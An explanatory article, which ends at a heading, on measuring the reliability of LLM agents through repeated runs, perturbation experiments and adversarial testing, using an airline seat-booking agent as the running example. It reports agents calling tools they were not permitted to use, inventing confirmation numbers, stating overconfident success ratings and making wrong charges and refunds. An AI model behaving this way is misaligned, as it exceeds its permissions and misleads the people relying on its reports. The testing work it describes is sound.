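# Sensitivity analysis and adversarial testing of LLM-based agents

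## What is being tested: agent pipelines and brittle decisions

An LLM-based agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions may be minor, such as looking up a baggage rule, or consequential, such as changing a reservation or deleting a file. Small changes in input can change a model's response, and an agent's actions have effects outside the conversation, so developers need to know under what conditions its decisions are reliable.

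Sensitivity analysis varies an agent's inputs, tools or intermediate steps in a controlled way and measures how much its decisions change. Adversarial testing searches for conditions under which the agent fails. Errors already have practical consequences in simpler systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cited by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. An agent with write access to the airline's bookings could also act on such an error.

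### The agent loop

The object under test is the *agent pipeline*, which consists of the language model, its instructions, its context (the text it receives at each step), its tools and the *harness* that connects them. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search. The harness is ordinary code that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces limits.

OpenAI's guide *Running agents* describes how these parts work together in the company's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. The harness calls the model with the current input and inspects the output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If the output hands the conversation to another agent, the harness switches to that agent and continues. If the output is a final answer with no further tool call, the run ends. According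 to the Python edition of the guide, the harness also stops with an error when the run exceeds a maximum number of turns, and it can raise errors when a tool takes too long or the model produces a malformed tool call. Anthropic, another AI developer, describes the same cycle in the documentation for its own agent software.

Because each result enters the next context, an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later choice. Testers therefore keep the *trajectory*, the ordered record of a run's model outputs, tool calls, tool results and state changes. They also need an *oracle*, such as a line of code, a human reader or a second language model, to decide whether the run was correct. In an example from an engineering guide by Anthropic, an agent may report in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An oracle that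 checks only the message would accept the run even if there were no reservation.

### One seat change, step by step

The worked example is a small airline customer-service program from the Agents SDK. A triage agent receives every request and passes it to one of two specialists, a question-answering agent with a lookup tool or a seat-booking agent with a seat-update tool. Either specialist can return the conversation to the triage agent. AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent* reproduces the code, which is short enough to read in full. Suppose a customer asks to move to seat 12C.

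1. The harness sends the request to the triage agent, whose instructions tell it little more than to delegate questions to the appropriate agent. The model should choose the seat-booking agent. It could instead choose the question-answering agent, or reply by itself.
2. The harness makes the handover and writes a random flight number, between FLT-100 and FLT-999, into the shared record of the conversation. No booking system supplies this number. If the customer breaks off to ask about baggage, goes back through triage and then returns to the seat change, the harness draws a new one.
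3. The seat-booking agent has instructions to ask for the confirmation number, then for the desired seat, and then to call the update tool. The model could skip a question, fill in a confirmation number that the customer never gave, or confuse the old seat with the new one.
4. The harness runs the update tool with the two values from the model. The tool stores them, checks that a flight number exists, and returns a message that it has updated the seat. It does not check that the seat exists, that it is free, or that the confirmation number belongs to a booking. The order of operations also matters: if the flight-number check failed, the new seat would already be in the record.
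5. The harness adds the tool's message to the context and the model writes a reply. The reply could misstate the seat, or the model could request the update a second time.

Pan and colleagues' catalogue of failures includes several of these as operational-loop failures, in which a system chooses the wrong tool, skips a validation step, retries without limit or escalates too late, even though each output looks plausible. The random flight number and the missing seat check, by contrast, are in ordinary code and would remain even if the model were perfect.

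Some of these errors have occurred in actual runs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, ran the same program with gpt-4.1-mini. They wrote a request to tempt the seat-booking agent into using the lookup tool, which is outside its permissions. The seat-booking agent did not try to use it, but the triage agent, which has no tools, did. Their test harness had put a stand-in where the forbidden tool would be, to log and refuse the attempt. Each test ran once, so the result shows that such a stray call can happen but not how often.

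### Reliability, average accuracy and brittle decisions

Average accuracy is the share of tasks in a test set that an agent completes correctly. Reliability is a narrower and more demanding claim. For Pan and colleagues, it concerns whether a system dependably performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. They require anyone who claims reliability to define failure, describe the conditions (the "operational envelope"), and provide evidence for that exact configuration. In the airline example, the definition of failure has to settle whether a correct seat change counts as a success if the agent first tried to alter another passenger's booking. A definition that covers only final outcomes would count it as a success.

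The *operational profile* describes how often the agent will meet each task and condition in use, within the boundaries set by the envelope. Suppose the airline agent answers 99% of baggage questions correctly and completes 80% of seat changes. A test set with equal numbers of both gives an average accuracy of 89.5%. If nine in ten real customers want a seat change and the rest ask about baggage, the same agent's accuracy in use is 81.9%.

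Averages also hide how failures arise. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to something the agent receives, made to see whether its behaviour changes. A *brittle decision* is a choice whose probability shifts greatly under a perturbation that should not affect it. Let *p(x)* be the probability that the agent makes the right choice on request *x*, and let *x′* be the same request reworded. The choice is brittle if |*p(x)* − *p(x′)*| is large, as when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40. If both are 0.05, the agent is consistently wrong, and rewording the request will neither expose the problem nor fix it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements of language models on this distinction, separating the difficulty of the task itself from the variability caused by the prompt.

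The airline code contains an example of each. The lookup tool searches the question for fixed strings, including "seats" and "plane". If the model passes on the question "Which seats have extra legroom?", the tool returns the seating plan. If it passes on "Which seat has extra legroom?", the tool returns an apology because "seat" does not match "seats", and the agent's instructions then require it to send the customer back to triage. By contrast, the update tool returns a success message for a request for seat 99Z on this 120-seat aircraft, however the customer phrases it. A tester who only compared phrasings would miss this consistent error because the result never changes.

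Results can also differ because of *run-to-run variability*, the variation between runs of the same task when the tester has changed nothing. It arises largely because models choose their words partly at random, and it is easy to mistake for brittleness. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.6 on both wordings of a request, and the tester runs each wording once, the two results will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the rewording has no effect. A single pair of runs therefore cannot establish that a decision is brittle.

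### How much does behaviour move, and can a failure be found?

Sensitivity analysis measures the size of an effect, such as a ten-percentage-point fall in completed seat changes when customers make typing errors. For the result to be informative, the tester must choose the perturbations in advance, and should report the cases with no effect as well as those with one. *Adversarial testing* searches for inputs or conditions that make the agent fail, instead of sampling typical ones. Its basic result is an example, such as a conversation in which the agent changes the wrong booking. The example proves that the failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often customers will meet it, because the tester was deliberately searching for failures. If a search finds no failures, a different search or a larger budget might still find some.

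Testers often summarise adversarial results as an *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the targeted failure under stated rules. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, recalculates the success rate of its attempts to mislead these agents under four thresholds for success, from 20% down to 1% on its error measure. Rates are hard to compare without the threshold and the number of tries the attacker had.

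*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives the most explicit account of how sensitivity analysis and adversarial testing fit together. It covers systems of several agents in which one organisation controls how the agents are configured and deployed. It traces unreliable behaviour to four properties of the individual agent: uneven capabilities with consistent weak spots, sensitivity to small input changes, performance that degrades as a conversation gets longer, and randomness. An error from any of these can spread through a group of agents because the next agent typically accepts what it receives.

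Their primary tool for assessing such failures is capability benchmarking across many tasks and settings. For brittleness in particular they then name three techniques:

- input sensitivity analysis, which rephrases prompts or varies formats and measures how the output changes;
- adversarial scenarios, which present inputs likely to induce failure, such as contradictory information or an invitation to act outside the agent's role;
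- system-level red teaming, in which testers create difficult situations for the whole group of agents and follow how an error travels.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K units", and the purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number. In the sensitivity test, the team locates the weakness by feeding the forecasting agent the same quantity in several notations ("105K", "105,000", "105 000") and recording the error rate for each. In the red-team exercise, the team plants the wrong number on purpose and measures the consequences by adding up the cost of materials, overtime and freight. Reid and colleagues offer this scheme for organising the methods as guidance. They report no measurements of their own, so the scheme doesn't show how well the methods perform.

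The boundary between sensitivity analysis and adversarial testing is blurry, and Reid and colleagues treat it that way. They define red teaming as deliberately perturbing a system's conditions to uncover vulnerabilities, and they suggest adversarial testing as a way to reveal sensitivity to the format of messages between agents. A tester who tries twenty rewordings of a request and reports the average shift is doing sensitivity analysis, while one who keeps rewording it until the agent updates the wrong booking, and reports that wording, is doing adversarial testing. *AgentWorld* (2026) combines the two methods on five customer-support tasks. At each required intermediate state, it compares eight ordinary continuations of the run with eight under each of eight perturbations. It finds that pass rates hide brittleness along the trajectory, although eight runs per condition leave considerable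 uncertainty about any single state.

### What each test holds fixed and what it varies

*Fault injection* means deliberately making a tool, message or service fail during a run. A *silent fault* produces plausible but wrong content and no error message, such as a baggage limit of 70 pounds when the airline's rule is 50. Because the trajectory contains no explicit sign of the error, detecting a silent fault depends mostly on the oracle.

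Some evaluations combine several designs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats reliability as a surface with separate axes for consistency, robustness to perturbed requests and tolerance of faults. *AgentPerturb* (2026) keeps the task valid but corrupts information in one of three ways at one of four places in the pipeline. The basic designs are easier to interpret when used separately.

| Test | Holds fixed | Varies |
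|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Task, pipeline and starting state | Nothing; any differences are run-to-run variability |
| Paired perturbation | The correct answer and the rest of the pipeline | One input, such as the customer's wording |
| Many-factor experiment | The set of tasks and the range of each factor | Several factors together, such as model, prompt and tools |
| Fault injection | The customer's request and the agent's configuration | What a tool, message or service delivers |
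| Replay with a changed step | The trajectory up to a chosen point | The step at that point; the rest runs afresh |
| Adversarial search | The pipeline and the definition of failure | Inputs or conditions, often in response to earlier attempts |

Two further measures concern the tests themselves. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of items that a test suite has exercised. The items might be code branches, tools, permissions or input combinations. A suite that tests only successful seat changes would exercise one of the airline's two tools. *Mutation score* is the share of planted code faults that a test suite detects. To measure it, the tester keeps the suite and its oracles fixed and changes the program, for instance by deleting the flight-number check, then sees whether any test fails.

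## Repeating an unchanged task: how much the agent varies by itself

Runs of an unchanged task can differ by chance, so a tester who wants to know whether rewording a seat request matters first has to measure how often the result changes when the wording stays the same.

If the airline agent completes each of 50 seat changes in 80% of runs, it will pass and then fail in 16% of pairs of unchanged runs (0.8 × 0.2). A tester who ran each request once as written and once reworded would therefore see about eight false alarms, even if the rewording had no effect. The share rises to 20% if the tester first discards the tasks that failed under the original wording, because each remaining task still has a 20% chance of failing on the next run.

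### Why identical runs differ, even at temperature zero

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoder, the code that selects the next token, usually draws one at random using these probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, so in principle the same input always gives the same output.

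In practice it doesn't, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and in fast numerical code the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). The last digits of the scores then shift, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, gives varying server load as the main cause, because load determines batch size. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors also alters the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

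People who run their own models can use serving software whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a tester who rents a model through a company's interface usually has no such control. They also list sources of variation outside the model, including retrieved documents, retries, timeouts, clocks and live databases. In the airline program, the harness writes a random flight number into the record. Two runs with identical model outputs would therefore still end with different records, and an oracle that compared the whole record with a stored answer would report a failure.

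Small differences can grow over the course of a run, just as early mistakes do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of variation between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with unit tests that decide whether a repair works. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations through all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

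In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At the 94th, one run turned to searching for the class and the other to checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

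Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero with the same agent program. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model answers each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating the test can average out randomness within a question, but it cannot reduce variance between questions.

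Bjarnason and colleagues tested open models of moderate strength, but newer and stronger models also vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) includes two trials of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on each of 18 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a circuit by experimenting on its pins. Without guidance about the circuit's function, a model's two scores on the same task differed by an average of 15.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. With guidance, the average differences fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. These figures are rough because they come from only two trials on 18 tasks.

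Benchmark averages vary much less between runs than results on individual tasks, because the changes partly cancel. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), the overall pass rates of three models had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points across three runs, yet between 7 and 22 of the 100 tasks, depending on the model, passed in some runs and failed in others. These counts miss some unstable tasks, because a task with a 90% success rate still passes all three runs 73% of the time.

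Some of the variation may also come from the oracle. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points when two agents repeated the whole benchmark, and of 0.95 and 0.79 when a language model judged the same stored trajectories again. It concludes that both sources of variation are small and neither changed the models' ranking. These results support the ranking, but they are little help in predicting whether one particular seat change will go through.

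*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes runs in which the agent calls the same tools in the same order but fills in different values. The airline agent could likewise call its update tool every time but enter the wrong confirmation number in some runs. Longer tasks also give runs more chances to diverge. In *ARIA* (2026), which tests agents on car infotainment systems, scenarios with one to three navigation steps ended the same way in all five runs, while those with more than seven were unstable, mostly because some runs ran out of retries or reached the step limit. That experiment covered only six scenarios, but the result fits the cascade that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

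### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a single task with success rate *p*, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

The first comes from code generation, where a programmer can produce several candidates and keep one that passes the tests. The second comes from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and suits the airline agent better because a successful run for one customer doesn't help another whose booking the agent has damaged.

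The tester does not know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)  and  pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2), or 6/10. The tester computes this estimate for each task and then averages over tasks. Computing pass^2 from the average success rate would give the wrong answer, because it would treat all tasks as equally hard.

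The two measures can differ widely. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), one agent attempted each of 107 operations-research tasks three times, solving 47 at least once and 14 every time. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the average success rate was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting the all-of-*k* figure for reliability claims.

Both measures depend on accuracy as well as steadiness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two with *outcome consistency*, the mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)². The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always passes or always fails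 scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0.

Two agents can both have 50% accuracy when one always passes the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance of passing each task.

| Measure | Always passes the same half | Flips a coin on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Outcome consistency, true value | 1 | 0 |
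| Outcome consistency, expected from five runs | 1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows that the estimate is biased upward. Five coin flips can't split evenly, so the observed success rate is never exactly one half, and the agent looks more consistent than it is. With *K* runs per task, the estimate is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average, which is 0.2 for the coin-flipper at *K* = 5. Replacing the observed score *Ĉ* with (*KĈ* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias. The score also needs to be reported with accuracy, because an agent that fails every task every time has perfect outcome consistency.

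### Comparing two conditions with paired, repeated runs

The same reasoning applies when the tester does change something, including in the one-input designs of *AgentPerturb*. Five runs of a task under each wording are rarely enough to show that the wording matters. Suppose the airline agent completes four of five seat changes under the original wording and two of five under a new one. An agent with a constant 60% success rate would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about a third of such comparisons.

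A sounder procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the tasks and the perturbation in advance, and restore the same starting state before every run.
2. Run each task *K* times under each condition. Alternate between conditions, so that a busy server or an unannounced model update affects both.
3. For each task, subtract the baseline success rate from the perturbed one.
4. Average these differences over the *n* tasks. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*.
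5. Compare two batches of unchanged runs in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, on two samples from the same model, and any clear "effect" there points to a fault in the procedure.

Taking differences within tasks removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. In one of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the comparison by a third. Averaging within each task first also avoids the common mistake of treating ten runs of one task as ten independent tasks, which makes the standard error too small, according to the statistical software library *evalci* (2026).

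Miller's formula gives the number of tasks the comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances under the two conditions. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is about 7.85. The table assumes that the agent's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes both run-to-run variances 1/6, and that the perturbation's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The first and last rows omit ω² because they concern only the tasks tested.

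| Comparison | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One task, falling from 80% | 290 runs per condition | 1,090 runs per condition |
| Many tasks, one run each per condition | 270 tasks | 1,080 tasks |
| Many tasks, five runs each per condition | 60 tasks (300 runs) | 240 tasks (1,200 runs) |
| A fixed set of 26 tasks | 10 runs per task (260 runs) | 40 runs per task (1,050 runs) |

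Detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 300 runs per condition, and a 5-point difference takes a little over 1,000. An agent whose results vary less needs fewer. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly estimate from their own data that a 5-point difference takes two full passes over 500 tasks, or 1,000 attempts per agent, and that a 2-point difference takes nine passes. If new tasks are easy to write and the tester only wants the average effect, adding tasks is slightly better than repeating existing ones. Repeats are necessary for finding out which decisions are brittle. Failures that occur once in a thousand runs need a different calculation, which bounds the failure rate.

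### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these ideas most broadly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of tau-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and passes if the final database matches the correct one. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

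Each model attempted each task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where possible and left reasoning models, which do not offer the setting, at their defaults. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, imitating the typing errors and abbreviations of real users. A separate test injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and another changed field names and the formats of dates and times.

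| Dimension | Metrics | How the group measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five unchanged runs of each task |
| Robustness | Faults, environment changes, paraphrases | Accuracy under the change divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
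| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | GPT-4o's reading of each trajectory |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. Over about two years of releases, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The study's design does not rule out two other explanations: a weak model can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time,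 and the reasoning models did not run at temperature zero.

The models differed more in how they handled paraphrases than in how they handled faults or environment changes. On tau-bench, most of the leading models coped well with rewording, while on GAIA several lost a good deal of accuracy. The group attributes this to tau-bench allowing only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search. However, not every paraphrase was equivalent to its original. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one of its published paraphrases names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

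Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults, and the group finds it counterintuitive that agents should handle technical failures better than rewording. The published pseudocode suggests a simpler reason. The wrapper around each tool selects 20% of calls for a fault, but it first retries each selected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) then return a fault to the agent. An agent making ten tool calls would meet at least one fault in about 19% of runs. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional faults, but not how they would perform if 20% of calls returned one.

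The robustness scores are also less precise on tau-bench because it has fewer tasks. With five runs per condition and the variance assumed above, the smallest change that can be reliably detected is about 14 points with tau-bench's 26 tasks and about 6 with GAIA's 165. The cap also biases the scores slightly downward, because it removes chance gains under a perturbation but keeps chance losses. Even an agent with no sensitivity to perturbations would average slightly below 1.

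Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but nearly all of them remained severely overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination, which is whether an agent gives higher confidence ratings to the tasks it gets right, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. An airline that wanted to pass doubtful cases to human staff would depend on discrimination more than on calibration, and on tau-bench only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were even modestly useful for this.

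The newest models also broke fewer rules. On tau-bench, the most frequent violations were wrong charges and refunds. The group reports that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the way it converts the judge's scores favors that result. The instructions for the judge, GPT-4o, describe scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data, but the metric counts them as medium.

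Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used two benchmarks with one agent program for each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose metrics and weights subjectively. Testing at temperature zero may also overstate an agent's reliability at the settings that give the best accuracy. Consistency is not always desirable, because a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. They call their metrics a working operationalisation because the field has not yet agreed on what counts as an agent's failure or on the operational profile that a classical reliability figure requires.

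### Does enough capability make reliability measures redundant?

One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but argue that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. Developers can find and fix the failures, or route those tasks to a person, if an agent always fails the same tasks, but not if it fails different ones in each run.

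For outcome consistency, the objection is strong only when an agent is almost always right. An agent with average accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. At 50% accuracy, the score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency is therefore nearly redundant at 99% accuracy, but at 90% it can still range from 0.64 to 1. Robustness has no such minimum, because an agent's accuracy on the original requests does not limit how far its accuracy can fall when customers word them differently.

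## Changing one input at a time: paired perturbation experiments

To measure how far accuracy falls when customers word their requests differently, a tester runs each task in two versions, one as written and one with a single change, and compares the results. Both versions use the same model, tools and starting state. If the results differ consistently across repeated runs, the change is the likely cause.

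### Building a matched pair

For the airline agent, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a task with a checkable outcome. A customer with confirmation number ABC123 asks for seat 12C, and the oracle checks that the final record contains both values. It ignores the flight number, which the program draws at random.
2. Change one thing, and write down before any run what a correct agent should do with the new version.
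3. Check that the new version differs in only one respect, that the intended outcome is still the right one, and that the agent can still reach it.
4. Compare the two versions with paired, repeated runs, and read the trajectories of tasks that fail only under the change.

The second step matters because some changes ought to alter what the agent does.

| Change to the seat request | What a correct agent does |
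|---|---|
| The customer words it differently | Makes the same booking change |
| The tool definition lists the seat before the confirmation number | Makes the same booking change |
| The customer adds a long story about the trip | Makes the same booking change |
| The customer leaves out the confirmation number | Asks for it, then makes the same change |
| The customer names two different seats | Asks which one |
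| The customer asks for 14A instead of 12C | Records 14A and changes nothing else |

If the confirmation number is missing and the agent calls the update tool without asking for it, the agent has probably invented one. The airline's tool accepts any number, so the final record would look complete. The oracle therefore has to check the trajectory to confirm that the agent asked for the number before it called the tool.

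Mistakes in the third step are common, as in the published paraphrase that gave away part of the answer by naming Paris. *AgentPerturb* gives this check to a second language model that doesn't write the edits. The checker rejects a new version unless exactly one component has changed, the goal and the right answer are the same, at least one path to success remains, and the task still runs. When an edit removes information that the agent needs, the pipeline also adjusts the evaluation so that a simulated user supplies it if the agent asks.

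In one of its tasks, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The answer, 5,871.6 million dollars, is the target's earnings of 466 million times the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 and 4.5. The edit deleted the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent didn't look for the figure or ask about it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 million and reported 2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

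### AgentPerturb: four targets and three kinds of corruption

*AgentPerturb* divides an agent's input into four targets: the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool contract, which describes each tool's name, arguments and results. An edit to each target can remove needed information, add irrelevant information or introduce an error, which gives twelve families of perturbation. In the airline program, an error in the tool contract might be a description of the update tool as handling only window seats.

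The experiment used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across ordinary software applications, which an agent either passes or fails. Ten models ran each task once unchanged and once under each of the twelve perturbation families, all in the same harness. Each model therefore had 25 clean and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. Each loss in the table is the drop in score divided by the clean score.

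| Model | APEX-Agents, clean to perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean to perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 to 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 to 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 to 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 to 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 to 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 to 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 to 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 to 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 to 23.0 | 28.1% |
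| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 to 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 to 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 to 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 to 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 to 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 to 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 to 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 to 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 to 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 to 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 to 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 to 18.4 | 26.4% |

The relative loss is larger on Toolathlon, but in percentage points the average fall was 15.3 on APEX-Agents and only 6.6 on Toolathlon.

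Every model did worse on both benchmarks when the tasks were perturbed. If the perturbations had no effect, about half of the 20 comparisons should have shown an improvement, so the evidence for an average effect is good. The figures for individual models are much less reliable because each version of each task ran only once. A success rate near 25% over 25 single pass-or-fail runs has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, more than the average loss on Toolathlon. The clean success rates are the less reliable side of the comparison, since a single clean run is the baseline for all twelve perturbed runs of the same task, and a lucky pass inflates all twelve losses. GLM-5.2 passed four of its 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. Its relative loss would have been 41% with three passes and about 65% with five. Repeating the clean runs would have improved the experiment with the fewest extra runs.

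Kimi-K3's apparent robustness on APEX-Agents has the same weakness. Its clean score of 40.0 was the lowest of the ten and 28 points below its predecessor's, so it may have lost little because its clean runs went unusually badly. The published scores also contain a small inconsistency, because 25 single pass-or-fail runs cannot produce GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.0% on Toolathlon, even if some runs were unscored and left out.

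The losses also do not estimate the effect of everyday errors, because the model that wrote the edits was prompted to produce versions that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice. On Toolathlon, the group could use only the 25 of 79 tasks that had completed the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs within its computing budget. This selection may have removed tasks on which perturbed agents ran longest.

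### Where the agents were weak

The two benchmarks exposed different weaknesses in the five models with results for every family. On APEX-Agents, edits to the procedures lowered performance the most, and redundant information lowered it more than missing or incorrect information did, but the losses were spread fairly evenly over several families. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far more harmful than any other change. For the airline agent, the equivalent would be a customer forgetting to give the confirmation number.

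APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so for the context perturbations the generating model invented one and then corrupted it. The pair isolates the effect of the corruption only if the clean run includes the uncorrupted version of the same conversation. Otherwise, part of the performance loss may come from the extra text.

The group also concludes that sensitivity depends more on where the corruption is than on its type. Across models and tasks, losses from two families with the same target had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for two families of the same type and 0.39 for families that shared neither. The gaps are small, and the lower ends of their confidence intervals round to zero.

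Results for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, suggest that subtle errors in a tool contract do more harm than obvious ones, but the counts are very small. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, a net loss of four tasks out of 19, while removing a tool or adding a fake one each lowered it by about five points, a net loss of one task. A plausible explanation is that a false description produces no error message to alert the agent.

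The same model's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, an increase that success rates don't measure, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use hardly changed, so the increase came from a few runs that looped. In one trajectory from the study, carried-over notes contained the wrong tool names, and the agent guessed at argument formats until its sixth step, when it made a call that the clean run had made at its second.

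### Are more capable models more robust?

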